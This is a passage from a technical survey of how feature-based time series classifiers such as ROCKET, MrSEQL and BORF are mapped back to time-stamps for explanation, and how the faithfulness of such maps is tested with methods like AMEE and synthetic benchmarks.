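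The maximum has a location, but a wide filter computes it from nine values spread over much of the series. Some of these values may not be in the series, because ROCKET adds zeros at both ends for about half of its filters. When such a filter is centred on the first time-stamp, four of its nine values are added zeros. The location can also be somewhat arbitrary. If a recording contains ten nearly identical heartbeats, the maximum comes from whichever beat is slightly higher than the rest, and removing that beat would hardly change the maximum.

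The proportion of positive responses does not come from a single location in the series. In the earlier example, the filter −1, 0, 1 gave the responses 1, 1, 3, 3, −1 and −1 on the same series. The four positive responses raise the proportion equally, whatever their size, and the two negative ones keep it from reaching 1.

MultiRocket adds three summaries, which Middlehurst and colleagues list as the mean of the positive responses, the longest run of positive responses and the mean index of the positive responses. The longest run can be located in time. In the example, it consists of the first four placements, which cover time-stamps 1 to 6. The mean index is also a position, but the filter may not have responded there. If a filter responds only near time-stamps 10 and 90, the mean index is about 50.

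Such features are still in use. *In-Context Time Series Classification with Random Convolutional Features* (2026) feeds MultiRocket and Hydra features to a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained to classify rows of tables. Hydra's dilations are powers of two, so its filters span 9, 17, 33, 65 or 129 time-stamps in a series of 150. Its features accumulate the strongest and weakest responses over the whole series, so, like the proportion, they draw on every position.

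### Mapping ROCKET features back

The most complete published mapping for these features is ROCKET-LRP. Ling, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *ROCKET-LRP*, work backwards from the prediction:

1. Attribute the prediction to the maxima and proportions with SHAP or, for a linear classifier, with coefficient times value. Set the lowest 30% of these attributions to zero.
2. Give each maximum's attribution to the placement that produced it. Divide each proportion's attribution equally among the placements with a positive response.
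3. Divide each placement's attribution among the values the filter read there, in proportion to weight times value, as LRP does. Add up the results for all filters.

The second step is exact for a linear classifier explained by its coefficients. If a proportion has coefficient w and N⁺ of its m responses are positive, it contributes wN⁺/m to the score. Each positive placement therefore receives w/m, which is the amount it added to the score.

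The third step is a convention, and its results depend on the level of the series. The second row below shows how ROCKET-LRP distributes an attribution of 1 given to the proportion of 4/6 from the example. The third row shows the distribution after adding 10 to every value of the series.

| Value | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
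| After adding 10 | −2.75 | −2.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows add up to 1. The filter's weights sum to zero, as ROCKET's do, so adding 10 to every value changes none of its responses, and the classifier receives the same feature. But the strongest positive colour moves from the 5s to the 2s. Standardising each series removes differences in overall level between series, but a shape on a high plateau can still receive different colours from the same shape near zero. The final 4s receive zero in both rows, although the drop from 5 to 4 produced the two negative responses that lower the proportion.

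ROCKET-LRP nevertheless does well when the evidence spans only a few time-stamps. Ling and colleagues hid one cycle of a sine wave, ten time-stamps long, at a random place in noisy series and trained classifiers to detect it. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked time-stamps belonged to the wave. XGBoost is a classifier that combines many decision trees. The results for logistic regression use the model's coefficients. The last column shows the overlap expected from ten randomly chosen time-stamps.

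| Classifier and series length | ROCKET-LRP | SHAP on raw values | LIME on raw values | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 50 | 8.65 | 6.38 | 1.88 | 2.0 |
| XGBoost, 200 | 8.25 | 6.15 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Logistic regression, 50 | 8.39 | 6.38 | 1.88 | 2.0 |
| Logistic regression, 200 | 8.21 | 6.22 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

LIME was no better than chance. At length 50, the two classifiers have the same SHAP and LIME scores to two decimal places, which is unlikely for different models, so one pair may be a copying error. The advantage over SHAP also appears at length 200, where the classifiers' scores differ.

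Features drawn from the whole series, each giving only a vague location, can together locate ten time-stamps precisely if the evidence is in one place. Each filter also responds to the noise, but different filters do so at different places, so these contributions tend to even out over 5,000 filters. The filters that matter to the classifier respond at the same place, where the wave is, so their contributions add up.

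For logistic regression, starting from SHAP values instead of coefficients lowered the overlap to 7.53 at length 50 and 6.84 at length 200. This may be because SHAP compares each proportion with its average. A proportion can count against a class because too few responses were positive, and the second step then highlights those few positive responses.

In a second test, the label depended on whether one of three sequences contained a spike. ROCKET-LRP's highest-ranked value was within one time-stamp of a spike in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the classifier and the length, compared with 39% to 85% for SHAP. Ling and colleagues also applied the method to factory data consisting of 12 hourly averages from each of 35 sensors. A model retrained on the highest-ranked quarter of the values was 52% accurate, compared with 36% for a random quarter and 68% for all the values.

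None of these tests inserts a pattern that repeats through the whole series. The two classes of sine waves described earlier, with cycles of 8 and 10 time-stamps, show what could go wrong in that case. A filter with dilation 8 samples the 8-step wave at the same point of nine successive cycles, so it gets nine equal values, which cancel wherever the filter is placed because its weights sum to zero. The 10-step wave gives it unequal values, and its response rises and falls along the series. With a small negative bias and no zeros added at the ends, the proportion of positive responses is 0 for the first class and just under a half for the second, so this one feature separates the classes perfectly.

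For a 10-step wave, ROCKET-LRP would credit only the placements in the positive half of each cycle, although the other half is equally part of the rhythm. For an 8-step wave, it would have no placement to credit. This makes no difference if the feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value, because that product is zero. But SHAP can give the feature a large attribution, which ROCKET-LRP could not assign to any placement.

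### Describing a filter instead of placing it

Other work on ROCKET explains what a filter detects but not where in the time series it detects it. *Explanation of the Acoustic Features for Detecting a Cut Interruption* (Leiner, Bosse and Keck, 2024) uses a microphone in a laser cutting machine to detect failed cuts. Its method, reROCKET, searches random filters for the one whose maxima and proportions best separate the classes. It then passes a tone rising from 10 Hz to 8 kHz through that filter to find which frequencies the filter strengthens. The best filter weakened frequencies below about 800 Hz and strengthened those above.

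Under the conditions it was chosen for, the proportion from this one filter gave 90.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for ROCKET with 500 filters. The single filters chosen under three other conditions were 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the full models. At least on this task, describing one filter can therefore explain nearly everything a small classifier needs. The operator also still learns when the cut failed, because the system labels 62.5-millisecond windows that start 2 milliseconds apart. The window gives the time, so nobody has to map a feature back to the recording.

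X-ROCKET, from the company dida, gives each feature a readable name. Brunner's *Inside X-ROCKET* explains how it ties a feature to a filter, a set of channels and a threshold. The most important feature in dida's *X-ROCKET to the moon* has a pattern, a dilation of 2, a channel and a threshold, but no position in time.

A list of 20,000 such names is too long to be much use, so it helps to have fewer features. *Detach-ROCKET* (Uribarri, Ansuini and colleagues, 2023) refits the linear classifier repeatedly, each time discarding the 5% of features with the smallest coefficients. On the largest two-class data set in the UCR archive, this removed 98.9% of the features and raised accuracy by 0.6%. That would leave about 220 features, few enough to inspect. However, the classifier spreads weight across filters that respond similarly, so the choice of which to keep is partly arbitrary. *Classification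 of Raw MEG/EEG Data with Detach-Rocket Ensemble* (2024) links the important features to the channels of brain recordings, so a user can see which sensors mattered but not when.

### A pure cosine

The least local feature is a Fourier coefficient of the whole series. Suppose a classifier uses the power at one frequency, which is the squared strength of the wave with k cycles. Apart from a constant factor, it is

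P = (Σ xₙ cos(2πkn/N))² + (Σ xₙ sin(2πkn/N))²

where both sums run over the N time-stamps, numbered from 0. Let the series itself be a pure cosine of the same frequency, xₙ = cos(2πkn/N). The first sum is then N/2 and the second is zero, so the slope of P with respect to xₙ is N cos(2πkn/N). Gradient times input then gives the same cos² pattern as for the linear wave detector described earlier:

N cos²(2πkn/N)

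The table shows the result, divided by N, for N = 8 and k = 1, and then for the same wave shifted by two time-stamps.

| Time-stamp | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Attribution | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attribution after the shift | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The colour stretches over the whole series but vanishes wherever the wave crosses zero. Choosing another attribution method doesn't help. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero halves each number. Occlusion, which here sets one value at a time to zero, lowers P from 16 to 16 − 7cos²(2πn/8), so it produces the same stripes.

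The calculation correctly shows that a small change to the value at a zero crossing barely affects the power, while the same change at a crest affects it much more. But the crossings matter just as much to the rhythm, since a wave has to pass through zero to get from crest to trough. The shifted wave has exactly the same power, so the classifier treats the two series alike, yet the crests and crossings have swapped colours. This happens because the positions of the stripes depend only on where the wave starts, which has no effect on the feature.

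Averaging the maps over all eight starting points gives every time-stamp a value of ½. This flat map represents the feature more fairly, but it shows only that the evidence is everywhere.

### Window length and frequency

A shorter window places a rhythm more precisely in time but makes its frequency harder to identify. Neighbouring frequencies in a window's Fourier transform differ by one cycle per window. Waves that repeat every 8 and every 10 time-stamps complete 5 and 4 cycles in a window of 40, so 40 is the shortest window that gives each wave its own coefficient.

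The table shows how well shorter windows distinguish an 8-step wave from a 10-step wave. Each figure is the typical strength of a feature tuned to the 8-step wave on a 10-step wave of the same height, as a percentage of its strength on the 8-step wave.

| Window length | Strength recorded for the 10-step wave |
|---|---|
| 8 | 94% |
| 16 | 76% |
| 24 | 51% |
| 32 | 24% |
| 40 | 0% |

With a window of 8, a map can place the rhythm within 8 time-stamps, but the feature hardly distinguishes the two classes. With a window of 40, the feature separates them completely, but the map can only place the evidence within 40 time-stamps. The same trade-off lowered the short-time DFT-LRP scores as the windows shrank. The uncertainty principle limits the signal itself, so a better mapping cannot avoid this trade-off.

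The trade-off is mild if the frequencies are far apart. Waves with periods of 4 and 20 time-stamps differ by 0.2 cycles per time-stamp. A window of 20 time-stamps gives each wave its own coefficient, but a window of 5 is long enough for them to differ by one cycle. A classifier that only has to tell a fast tremor from a slow swing can therefore use short windows and produce fairly precise maps.

### Where a map over time is informative

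A time map works well for pieces of SAX words and the maxima of narrow filters, because the coloured stretch is short and its shape is visible. It is also useful for SFA words from windows much shorter than the series, if the user knows which wave each word describes. A plot over frequencies is more informative when the window is nearly as long as the series, or when the feature is a Fourier coefficient of the whole series.

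How precisely a proportion of positive responses can be placed in time depends on the series. A user can plot where the most heavily weighted filters responded positively. If the responses cluster, as they did around Ling and colleagues' hidden waves, a time map can show where the evidence is. It is better to describe the filter, as Leiner and colleagues did, if the responses recur at regular intervals throughout the series.

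A precise location shows where the evidence occurred in this series, but the classifier may not have used that position, because word counts and proportions change little when a shape moves. *Data-Efficient Spectral Classification of Hyperspectral Data Using MiniROCKET and HDC-MiniROCKET* (2025) notes that it is possible to build a data set on which MiniRocket barely beats guessing, and tests a variant that also encodes position. With ordinary MiniRocket features, colour on the dip near the end of a GunPoint series does not show that the same dip near the start would have counted for less.

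## What is lost between feature weights and the highlighted series

A map can colour exactly the 13 time-stamps that a piece of a SAX word may cover in a GunPoint series and still not reflect what the classifier did with that piece. MrSEQL and BORF turn a long list of words and weights into one number per time-stamp. Many different lists give the same numbers, and some of the rules for spreading the weights over time-stamps also distort the weights. The worked examples below apply the published equations and algorithms to small invented cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

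### Long words and flipped signs

BORF adds a word's full SHAP value to every time-stamp that its matches cover. It then multiplies the whole map by one factor so that the time-stamp values add up to the total SHAP value of the words in the series. This rescaling corrects the total but can leave each word's share of it wrong. Suppose one word has a SHAP value of 0.6 and covers 10 time-stamps, and another has a value of 0.4 and covers 40. Before rescaling, the map adds up to 10 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 22, so the factor is 1/22. The first word gets 6/22 = 0.27 of the total and the second gets 16/22 = 0.73, although the first contributed more to the prediction.

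The factor can also be negative. Suppose one word has a SHAP value of +1.0 and covers 10 time-stamps, and another has a value of −0.9 and covers 12. The SHAP values add up to 0.1, but the map adds up to 10 − 10.8 = −0.8. The factor is 0.1/(−0.8) = −0.125, which flips every sign on the map, so evidence for the class appears in the colour for evidence against it. If the words had covered 9 and 10 time-stamps, the map would have added up to zero and the factor would be undefined.

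A simple change avoids both problems. Instead of rescaling the whole map, divide each word's value by the number of time-stamps it covers:

ψᵢ = Σₖ (φₖ / |Tₖ|) · [i ∈ Tₖ]

Here |Tₖ| is the number of time-stamps covered by matches of word k. Each word's colour values now add up to its SHAP value, so the map needs no further scaling. Papadeas and colleagues already do the same for segments of a raw series.

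| SHAP value | Time-stamps covered | Word's total on BORF's map | Word's total after dividing by coverage | Colour per time-stamp after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First example* | | | | |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| *Second example* | | | | |
| +1.0 | 10 | −1.25 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| −0.9 | 12 | +1.35 | −0.9 | −0.075 |

The signs flip whenever the SHAP values and the unscaled map have sums with opposite signs, which can happen even when the evidence is not nearly balanced. If the negative word in the second example had a SHAP value of only −0.3 but covered 40 time-stamps, the SHAP values would add up to 0.7 and the map to 10 − 12 = −2, so the factor would be −0.35. Spinnato and colleagues do not give the factor for their examples, but users of the method can print it and discard maps where it is negative or very large.

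Dividing by coverage makes long words pale. In the first example, the shorter word is worth 1.5 times as much as the longer one, but its colour is six times as strong. BORF's own map keeps the ratio at 1.5, so it is better for comparing colours at single time-stamps, while dividing by coverage is better for seeing how much a whole stretch contributed.

### One of three matches

MrSEQL divides a feature's coefficient by the number of places where the feature occurs. If the coefficient is 0.06 and there are three matches, each receives 0.02. The score may not fall by 0.02 if one match disappears, because the change depends on how the classifier records repeated matches. The table shows the feature's contribution to the score if the classifier records only presence, if it counts matches, and if it compresses the count with the inverse hyperbolic sine, as BORF does.

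| Matches left | Presence | Count | Compressed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.053 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the feature records only whether a match is present, the score stays the same until the last of the three matches is removed, then drops by 0.06. The equal split is still defensible as an average, because each match is removed last in a third of the possible removal orders, which gives it a Shapley value of 0.02. But a person who corrects one of three faulty movements would see no change in the score. If the feature counts matches, each removal lowers the score by 0.06, three times what the map shows.

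It is only partly clear which column applies to MrSEQL. Its feature search comes from SEQL, a method for classifying sequences such as proteins. *Bounded Coordinate-Descent for Biological Sequence Classification in High Dimensional Predictor Space* (Ifrim and Wiuf, 2010) represents each training sequence as a row of zeros and ones, so SEQL uses presence. According to sktime's *MrSEQL*, a documentation page for the Python version, one mode of MrSEQL combines the predictions of several SEQL models, but the default uses SEQL only to select features and trains a separate logistic regression on them. Le Nguyen and colleagues drew their maps from a logistic regression of this kind and do not state whether it receives presence or counts. A user can find out by checking whether the table of features passed to the logistic regression contains any number above 1.

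BORF compresses its counts, so the effect of removing a match depends on how many remain. The first of three removals lowers the score by 0.022 and the last by 0.053, so no fixed amount per match is correct. Raw counts would give every window an exact share of the score, but median accuracy on 42 data sets fell from 82% to 80% when Spinnato and colleagues left out the compression.

If the classifier uses only the presence of a match, a more accurate display would mark all three matches equally and note that any one of them is enough. For compressed counts, the display could show both the change from removing one match and the change from removing all of them.

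### Words that are not there

The absence of a word from a series can determine a classifier's prediction, but an absent word has no time-stamps to colour. In the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel data, the word "1,1,1,1" stands for a flat stretch and usually occurs about ten times in a cylinder. Spinnato and colleagues found that BORF's classifier treated its absence as strong evidence for a bell or a funnel. One unusual cylinder did not contain the word, so a map of that series could not show one of the main reasons to doubt that it was a cylinder.

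An absent word's contribution also depends on the baseline. In the SHAP formula for a linear classifier, φ = w(x − E[x]), a word with a count of zero contributes −wE[x], where E[x] is the word's average count in the baseline.

Suppose a classifier separates cylinders from bells using the counts of two words, and the two classes are equally common. The plateau word has a weight of +0.1 in favour of cylinders and occurs on average three times in cylinders and once in bells. The climb word has a weight of −0.1 and occurs on average eight times in bells and never in cylinders. The series to explain is a cylinder in which the plateau word occurs three times and the climb word does not occur.

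| Baseline | Plateau word (on the map) | Climb word (not on the map) |
|---|---|---|
| No words at all | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average of all series | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average bell | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average cylinder | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same classifier and series. The map contains all the evidence when the baseline is empty, but only a fifth of it when the baseline is the average series. When the baseline is the average cylinder, there is nothing to explain, because the series is a typical cylinder.

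MrSEQL's map corresponds to the first row, since it spreads coefficients over matches and leaves out features that do not occur. If a series contained none of the selected features, the map would be blank and the class would depend only on the constant b. The classifier has to check the whole series to establish that a feature is missing, so the coloured region covers only the part where it found a match. That is less than "the region examined by the model in order to make predictions", which Le Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they wanted to show users.

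A low count causes a similar problem. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.1 and occurs once, while the average series contains it five times. Its SHAP value is 0.1 × (1 − 5) = −0.4, and BORF assigns all of this to the single match. The reader sees that shape marked as evidence against the class, although the negative value comes from the four missing matches. Removing the shape would lower the score further, because the word's SHAP value would fall to −0.5.

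BORF's second plot, which shows important missing words, is the best published remedy. Adding the total contribution of all missing words would let readers see how much of the decision the map covers. The plot also helps when a missing word has different meanings in different channels. In the finger-movement recordings, the absence of the falling shape "2,0" from three electrodes pushed the prediction towards the left hand, but Spinnato and colleagues found the opposite effect at an electrode on the back of the head.

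The caption should also name the baseline. The average bell is a sensible choice if the user asks why the series is a cylinder and not a bell, and the average series is if the user asks what makes this one unusual.

### The visible difference may not be the one that counted

Because SAX standardises each window, a spike with the values 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0 gives the same word as one with 0, 0, 8, 8, 0, 0. If the map colours the taller spike, a reader will probably assume that its height mattered, although the word doesn't encode height. A word from a longer window could encode some information about height, because the spike would be scaled relative to other movements nearby.

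This limits what the expert in the jump study could conclude. MrSEQL's map marked the first landing spike before a stumble, and the expert inferred that the acceleration differs just after the foot touches the ground. Doubling every value in a window would not change its word, so the difference must lie in the shape of the curve within the window. The map does not show whether the spike was wider, later or higher relative to its surroundings.

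Standardising also magnifies small fluctuations in flat windows, and MrSEQL's algorithm as published does not prevent this. BORF treats a window as flat if its standard deviation is at most 15% of that of the whole series. Without this threshold, BORF's median accuracy on the 42 data sets fell by 1.3 percentage points and its running time rose from 18 to 26 seconds, because it then has to handle more words that represent only noise.

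But the threshold makes a word depend on values far outside its window. Suppose a small wobble has a standard deviation of 0.16 in a series with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio, 0.16, is high enough for the wobble to get a word that describes its shape. If a taller spike elsewhere raises the standard deviation of the series to 1.2, the ratio drops to 0.13 and the same wobble counts as flat. A classifier could then use the word at the wobble to distinguish series with tall spikes from series with short ones. The map would colour the wobble, although the series visibly differ at the spike.

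FERRETS partly solves the problem of level and height by adding a word for the mean and standard deviation of each stretch. If the heavily weighted feature is that word, a display could label the stretch "level" or "height" so the reader doesn't have to guess. For ordinary SAX words, plotting the standardised window beside the original curve would show which differences the word cannot represent.

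### Dropped repeats

The version of MrSEQL that Le Nguyen and colleagues described in 2018 records a word for every window, but the later version keeps only the first word of each run of identical words, which makes the position of a match less precise.

The shortened list can also cause software to highlight the wrong time-stamps. If "abba abba abba abbc" becomes "abba abbc", the word "abbc" is second in the list but starts at time-stamp 4. The published mapping algorithm finds each feature's locations in the list of words and adds the weight there, but it has no step that converts these locations back to time-stamps. A program that follows it literally would place the colour too early, and the error would grow with each dropped repeat.

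Dropping repeats also changes how a feature's weight is divided among its matches. If ten neighbouring windows give the same word and one much later window gives it again, keeping every word produces 11 matches, and the run receives 10/11 (91%) of the colour. Dropping repeats leaves two matches, which receive half each. If the classifier records only whether a word is present, its score is the same in both cases, because reducing a run to a single word still leaves that word present.

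Software can avoid losing position by storing the first and last window of each run and colouring everything between them. This does not determine how to divide the weight between a long run and a single match, and neither does knowing that the feature is present.

### Words that occur together

Words overlap heavily, so several of a classifier's features often describe the same event. For example, Le Nguyen and Ifrim point out that "aaab" occurs wherever "aaabb" does. If one separates the classes, the other usually does too, so a test that ranks features one at a time will probably select both.

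The ten heaviest GunPoint features include two pairs in which one pattern contains the other. In windows of 53 time-stamps, "ddddb" and "db" each have a coefficient of 0.062, and every match of the first contains a match of the second. The other pair is "bbbbbbbaaa" (−0.056) and "bbbbbbaaa" (−0.061). Le Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that using many window lengths also produces strongly correlated features, because the features all come from the same series. They suggest that an extra filter might help, but did not use one because the classifier was already accurate.

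Correlated features do little harm to predictions but make the map partly arbitrary. Suppose "ddddb" and "db" always occur together in some data set, once per series, and their weights must sum to 0.12. Any two weights with that sum give the same score. A letter covers about 3.3 time-stamps, so "ddddb" covers about 17 and "db" covers the last 7 of them, and the map changes depending on how the weight is split between them.

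| Weight of "ddddb" | Weight of "db" | Colour on the first 10 time-stamps | Colour on the last 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

These four classifiers make identical predictions on this data set, but their maps range from leaving the low stretch before the rise unhighlighted to marking it as the most important part. The choice between them depends on the penalty used in training. SEQL combines two penalties that Ifrim and Wiuf describe. One is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.12 for each of the first three rows and so does not distinguish between them. The other is half the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.0072 for the first two rows and 0.0036 for the third, so it favours an equal split. The colour on the first ten time-stamps would then reflect the penalty as well as the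 data.

SHAP does not fix this, since its formula for a linear classifier starts from the same weights. MrSQM reduces the overlap by drawing pieces of words at random, and Le Nguyen and Ifrim describe the resulting features as noisier but more diverse. However, the map can change from one random draw to the next. It may be better to keep the features and treat words that always occur together as one group. The group's total is 0.12 in all four rows, and a display could mark the shared stretch of 7 time-stamps as certain and the other 10 as optional. Retraining the classifier on slightly different selections of the training series would also show which parts of the highlighting are stable.

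### Opposing evidence on the same stretch

A time-stamp can have no colour because no important word covers it, or because words for and against the class cancel out. Three of the GunPoint features can produce the second case. The feature "bbbcddddd" describes a fall and has a coefficient of −0.055, while "ddddb" and "db" describe a rise from a low level. They could cancel out if a window of 53 contains the letters "bbbcdddddb", a fall followed by a rise, and none of the three features occurs elsewhere in the series.

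| Letters | bbbcd | ddd | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "bbbcddddd" | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.055 | 0 |
| From "ddddb" | 0 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| From "db" | 0 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Map | −0.055 | 0.007 | 0.069 | 0.124 |

The three d's in the second column cover about ten time-stamps at the bottom of the trough. Two of the ten heaviest features depend on them, so flattening the trough could remove both features and change the evidence on each side. Yet these time-stamps look almost irrelevant on the map.

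Drawing separate maps for positive and negative contributions remedies this. On this stretch, the two maps would show 0.062 and −0.055 instead of the net 0.007. TimeSliver's tests on planted patterns support separating them, since its maps became less accurate when Pandey and colleagues merged the two kinds of evidence.

### Where, but not which property

Even a map without any of these faults gives only a location. In the last example, the strongest colour falls on the final b, where the curve has risen again. A reader could conclude that the classifier used the height at that point, the speed of the rise, or the length of the low stretch before it. The features narrow this down, because "db" requires a rise of two levels from one segment to the next, and "ddddb" also requires the curve to have stayed low for about 13 time-stamps beforehand. Neither depends on the actual height of the hand,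 because the window is standardised.

A display could therefore list the words behind any stretch the reader selects, with their window lengths and separate contributions. BORF's plots of typical stretches would help readers who do not want to decode letters. But the list would be long. No single GunPoint feature dominates, so the words just below the ten heaviest may matter nearly as much. Grouping words that occur together would shorten the list without discarding their weight.

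## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests have found

The sports expert's approval of MrSEQL's jump maps was weak evidence about what the classifier used. A more direct test is to corrupt parts of the series. If a map correctly identifies the time-stamps that matter, corrupting those should reduce the classifier's accuracy more than corrupting the rest.

### Disturbing the highlighted time-stamps

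In 2020, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *A Model-Agnostic Approach to Quantifying the Informativeness of Explanation Methods*, applied this check to MrSEQL's maps. Their test has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original training series. This classifier, which they call the referee, need not be the one that the map explains.
2. Rank the time-stamps of each test series by the size of their values on the map.
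3. Add noise to the top k% and record the referee's accuracy, for k from 0 to 100.
4. Repeat step 3, starting from the lowest-ranked time-stamps.
5. Compare the areas under the two accuracy curves.

In their example, ten time-stamps have the weights 9, 58, 46, 15, 75, 78, 57, 48, 36 and 17. With k = 20, the test disturbs time-stamps 5 and 6 in one copy of the series, and 1 and 4 in the other. The area under a curve is

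eLoss = ½ Δk Σᵢ (accᵢ₋₁ + accᵢ)

where Δk is the step between levels of k, as a fraction, and accᵢ is the accuracy at step i. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 on the original series and 0.5 when every value is disturbed. If disturbing the top half gives 0.6, the area is ½ × 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.65. If disturbing the bottom half gives 0.8, the area is 0.75. The top half did more damage, so the map passes.

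Nguyen and colleagues compared MrSEQL's maps with LIME applied to MrSEQL and with class activation maps. A class activation map comes from a neural network that averages its last layer's outputs over time before classifying. Multiplying the outputs at each time-stamp by the class's weights gives that time-stamp's share of the class's score. The referee classifiers were MrSEQL, ROCKET and WEASEL, and the five data sets included GunPoint, Coffee and the jumps.

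On GunPoint, MrSEQL's maps passed with all three referees. On the jumps, the three kinds of map had nearly the same effect, and MrSEQL's was slightly ahead with two of the three referees. Although the numbers alone support only a near tie, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that MrSEQL's maps were the most informative, partly because they marked the stretches that the sports expert had named.

### AMEE: several disturbances and several referees

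The 2020 test used one kind of noise, which was often too weak to change any predictions. The same group later ran the test with default settings on ten synthetic data sets. On four of them, it gave the same score to every map, including a random map and the correct map.

Their replacement, AMEE, appeared in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023). AMEE overwrites the chosen values in four ways: with the average at that time-stamp over the data set, the average over all time-stamps, or random noise around either average. The candidate referee classifiers are MrSEQL, ROCKET, WEASEL 2.0, a ResNet and a nearest-neighbour classifier that allows for stretching in time. A candidate is used on a data set only if its accuracy there is at least average or at least 90%.

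For each pair of a referee and a disturbance, AMEE rescales the areas so that the best map gets 0 and the worst gets 1. It averages each map's scores over all pairs, rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts them from 1. The result, called Explanation Power, is 1 for the best map in the comparison and 0 for the worst.

The table shows some of the results on 15 real data sets. SHAP here treats segments of the raw series as features, as in timeXplain.

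| Data set | MrSEQL's own map | SHAP on MrSEQL | SHAP on ROCKET | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| GunPoint | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Coffee | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| ECGFiveDays | 0.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Trace | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

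MrSEQL's mapped-back maps did badly, beating the random map on only 6 of the 15 data sets, coming last of nine on five and never coming first. Their good scores came on the data sets that earlier papers had used to illustrate them. The 0.89 on GunPoint is weaker evidence than it looks, because LIME on ROCKET did so poorly there that it set the zero of the scale, and even the random map reached 0.81. The results on the jumps and Coffee data sets are better support, since the random map scored far lower on them.

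The comparison with SHAP on MrSEQL is the most informative because both maps explain the same kind of classifier. SHAP did better on all 15 data sets, so a difference in what the classifiers had learned is unlikely to explain the gap. Some of it may come from the mapping faults described in the previous section, such as dividing a coefficient among matches or letting opposing words cancel out.

But the test also suits SHAP, which builds its maps much as AMEE tests them, by overwriting parts of the series and recording the effect. AMEE also takes the absolute values of MrSEQL's map, so a stretch that counts against the class ranks as high as one that supports it, even though disturbing it could strengthen the correct prediction.

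A random map has an advantage because it scatters the disturbed time-stamps. If a test disturbs 15 of GunPoint's 150 time-stamps, a single block in the middle overlaps 56 of the 109 windows of length 42, while random positions overlap nearly all of them. For a ROCKET filter that reads nine neighbouring values, the block overlaps 23 of 142 placements and the random positions about 88. A fairer control would be the map being tested, shifted along the series, which keeps the highlighted stretches intact. Scattering cannot explain all the results, however, because SHAP's maps also consist of blocks, and the random map came last on all ten synthetic data sets.

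### What a different referee measures

AMEE measures how much the classifiers in its panel depend on the highlighted regions. Nguyen and colleagues call this informativeness, which differs from faithfulness to a single model.

Suppose two classes differ in an early bump and a late dip, and either is enough to tell them apart. MrSEQL uses only the bump, while the referee classifiers mostly use the dip. A faithful map of MrSEQL marks the bump, but disturbing the bump leaves the referees' accuracy unchanged. The map therefore scores badly, while one that wrongly marked the dip would score well.

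The accuracy of the explained classifier also affects the score. On three of the five kinds of synthetic data, ROCKET was more accurate than MrSEQL, and SHAP and LIME maps of ROCKET scored higher than those of MrSEQL. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a sign that AMEE works, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the regions where the classes differ. But a test of faithfulness should not mark a map down because the classifier is less accurate, since a faithful map ought to show the regions the classifier relied on, even if they are the wrong ones.

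Using several referees protects against odd results from one of them. On the jumps, the random map ranked first by a clear margin when the ResNet was the referee, even though the ResNet was 92% accurate. A test of faithfulness, though, should use only the classifier that the map explains as the referee, and should record that classifier's score for the predicted class as well as its accuracy. AMEE includes MrSEQL as a possible referee of MrSEQL's own maps, but the averages above combine its results with those of the other referees.

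*Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (2025), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, continues this line of work. In its case studies with motion sensors and video, experts confirmed that the segments AMEE picked out were relevant to the classes, which is again evidence about regions of the data.

### Synthetic data with known answers

Researchers can avoid relying on experts by creating data in which they already know which values are informative. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), using 70 synthetic data sets of 50 channels and 50 time-stamps. In most of them, they added a constant to a known block of values for one class and subtracted it for the other. They then measured precision, the share of highlighted values that were informative, and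 recall, the share of informative values that the map highlighted.

Many maps failed even though the networks were over 95% accurate. These maps often marked the right time-stamps, but with nearly every channel included. Ismail and colleagues also found that the maps whose highlighted values caused the steepest fall in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall is not enough to show that a map is correct.

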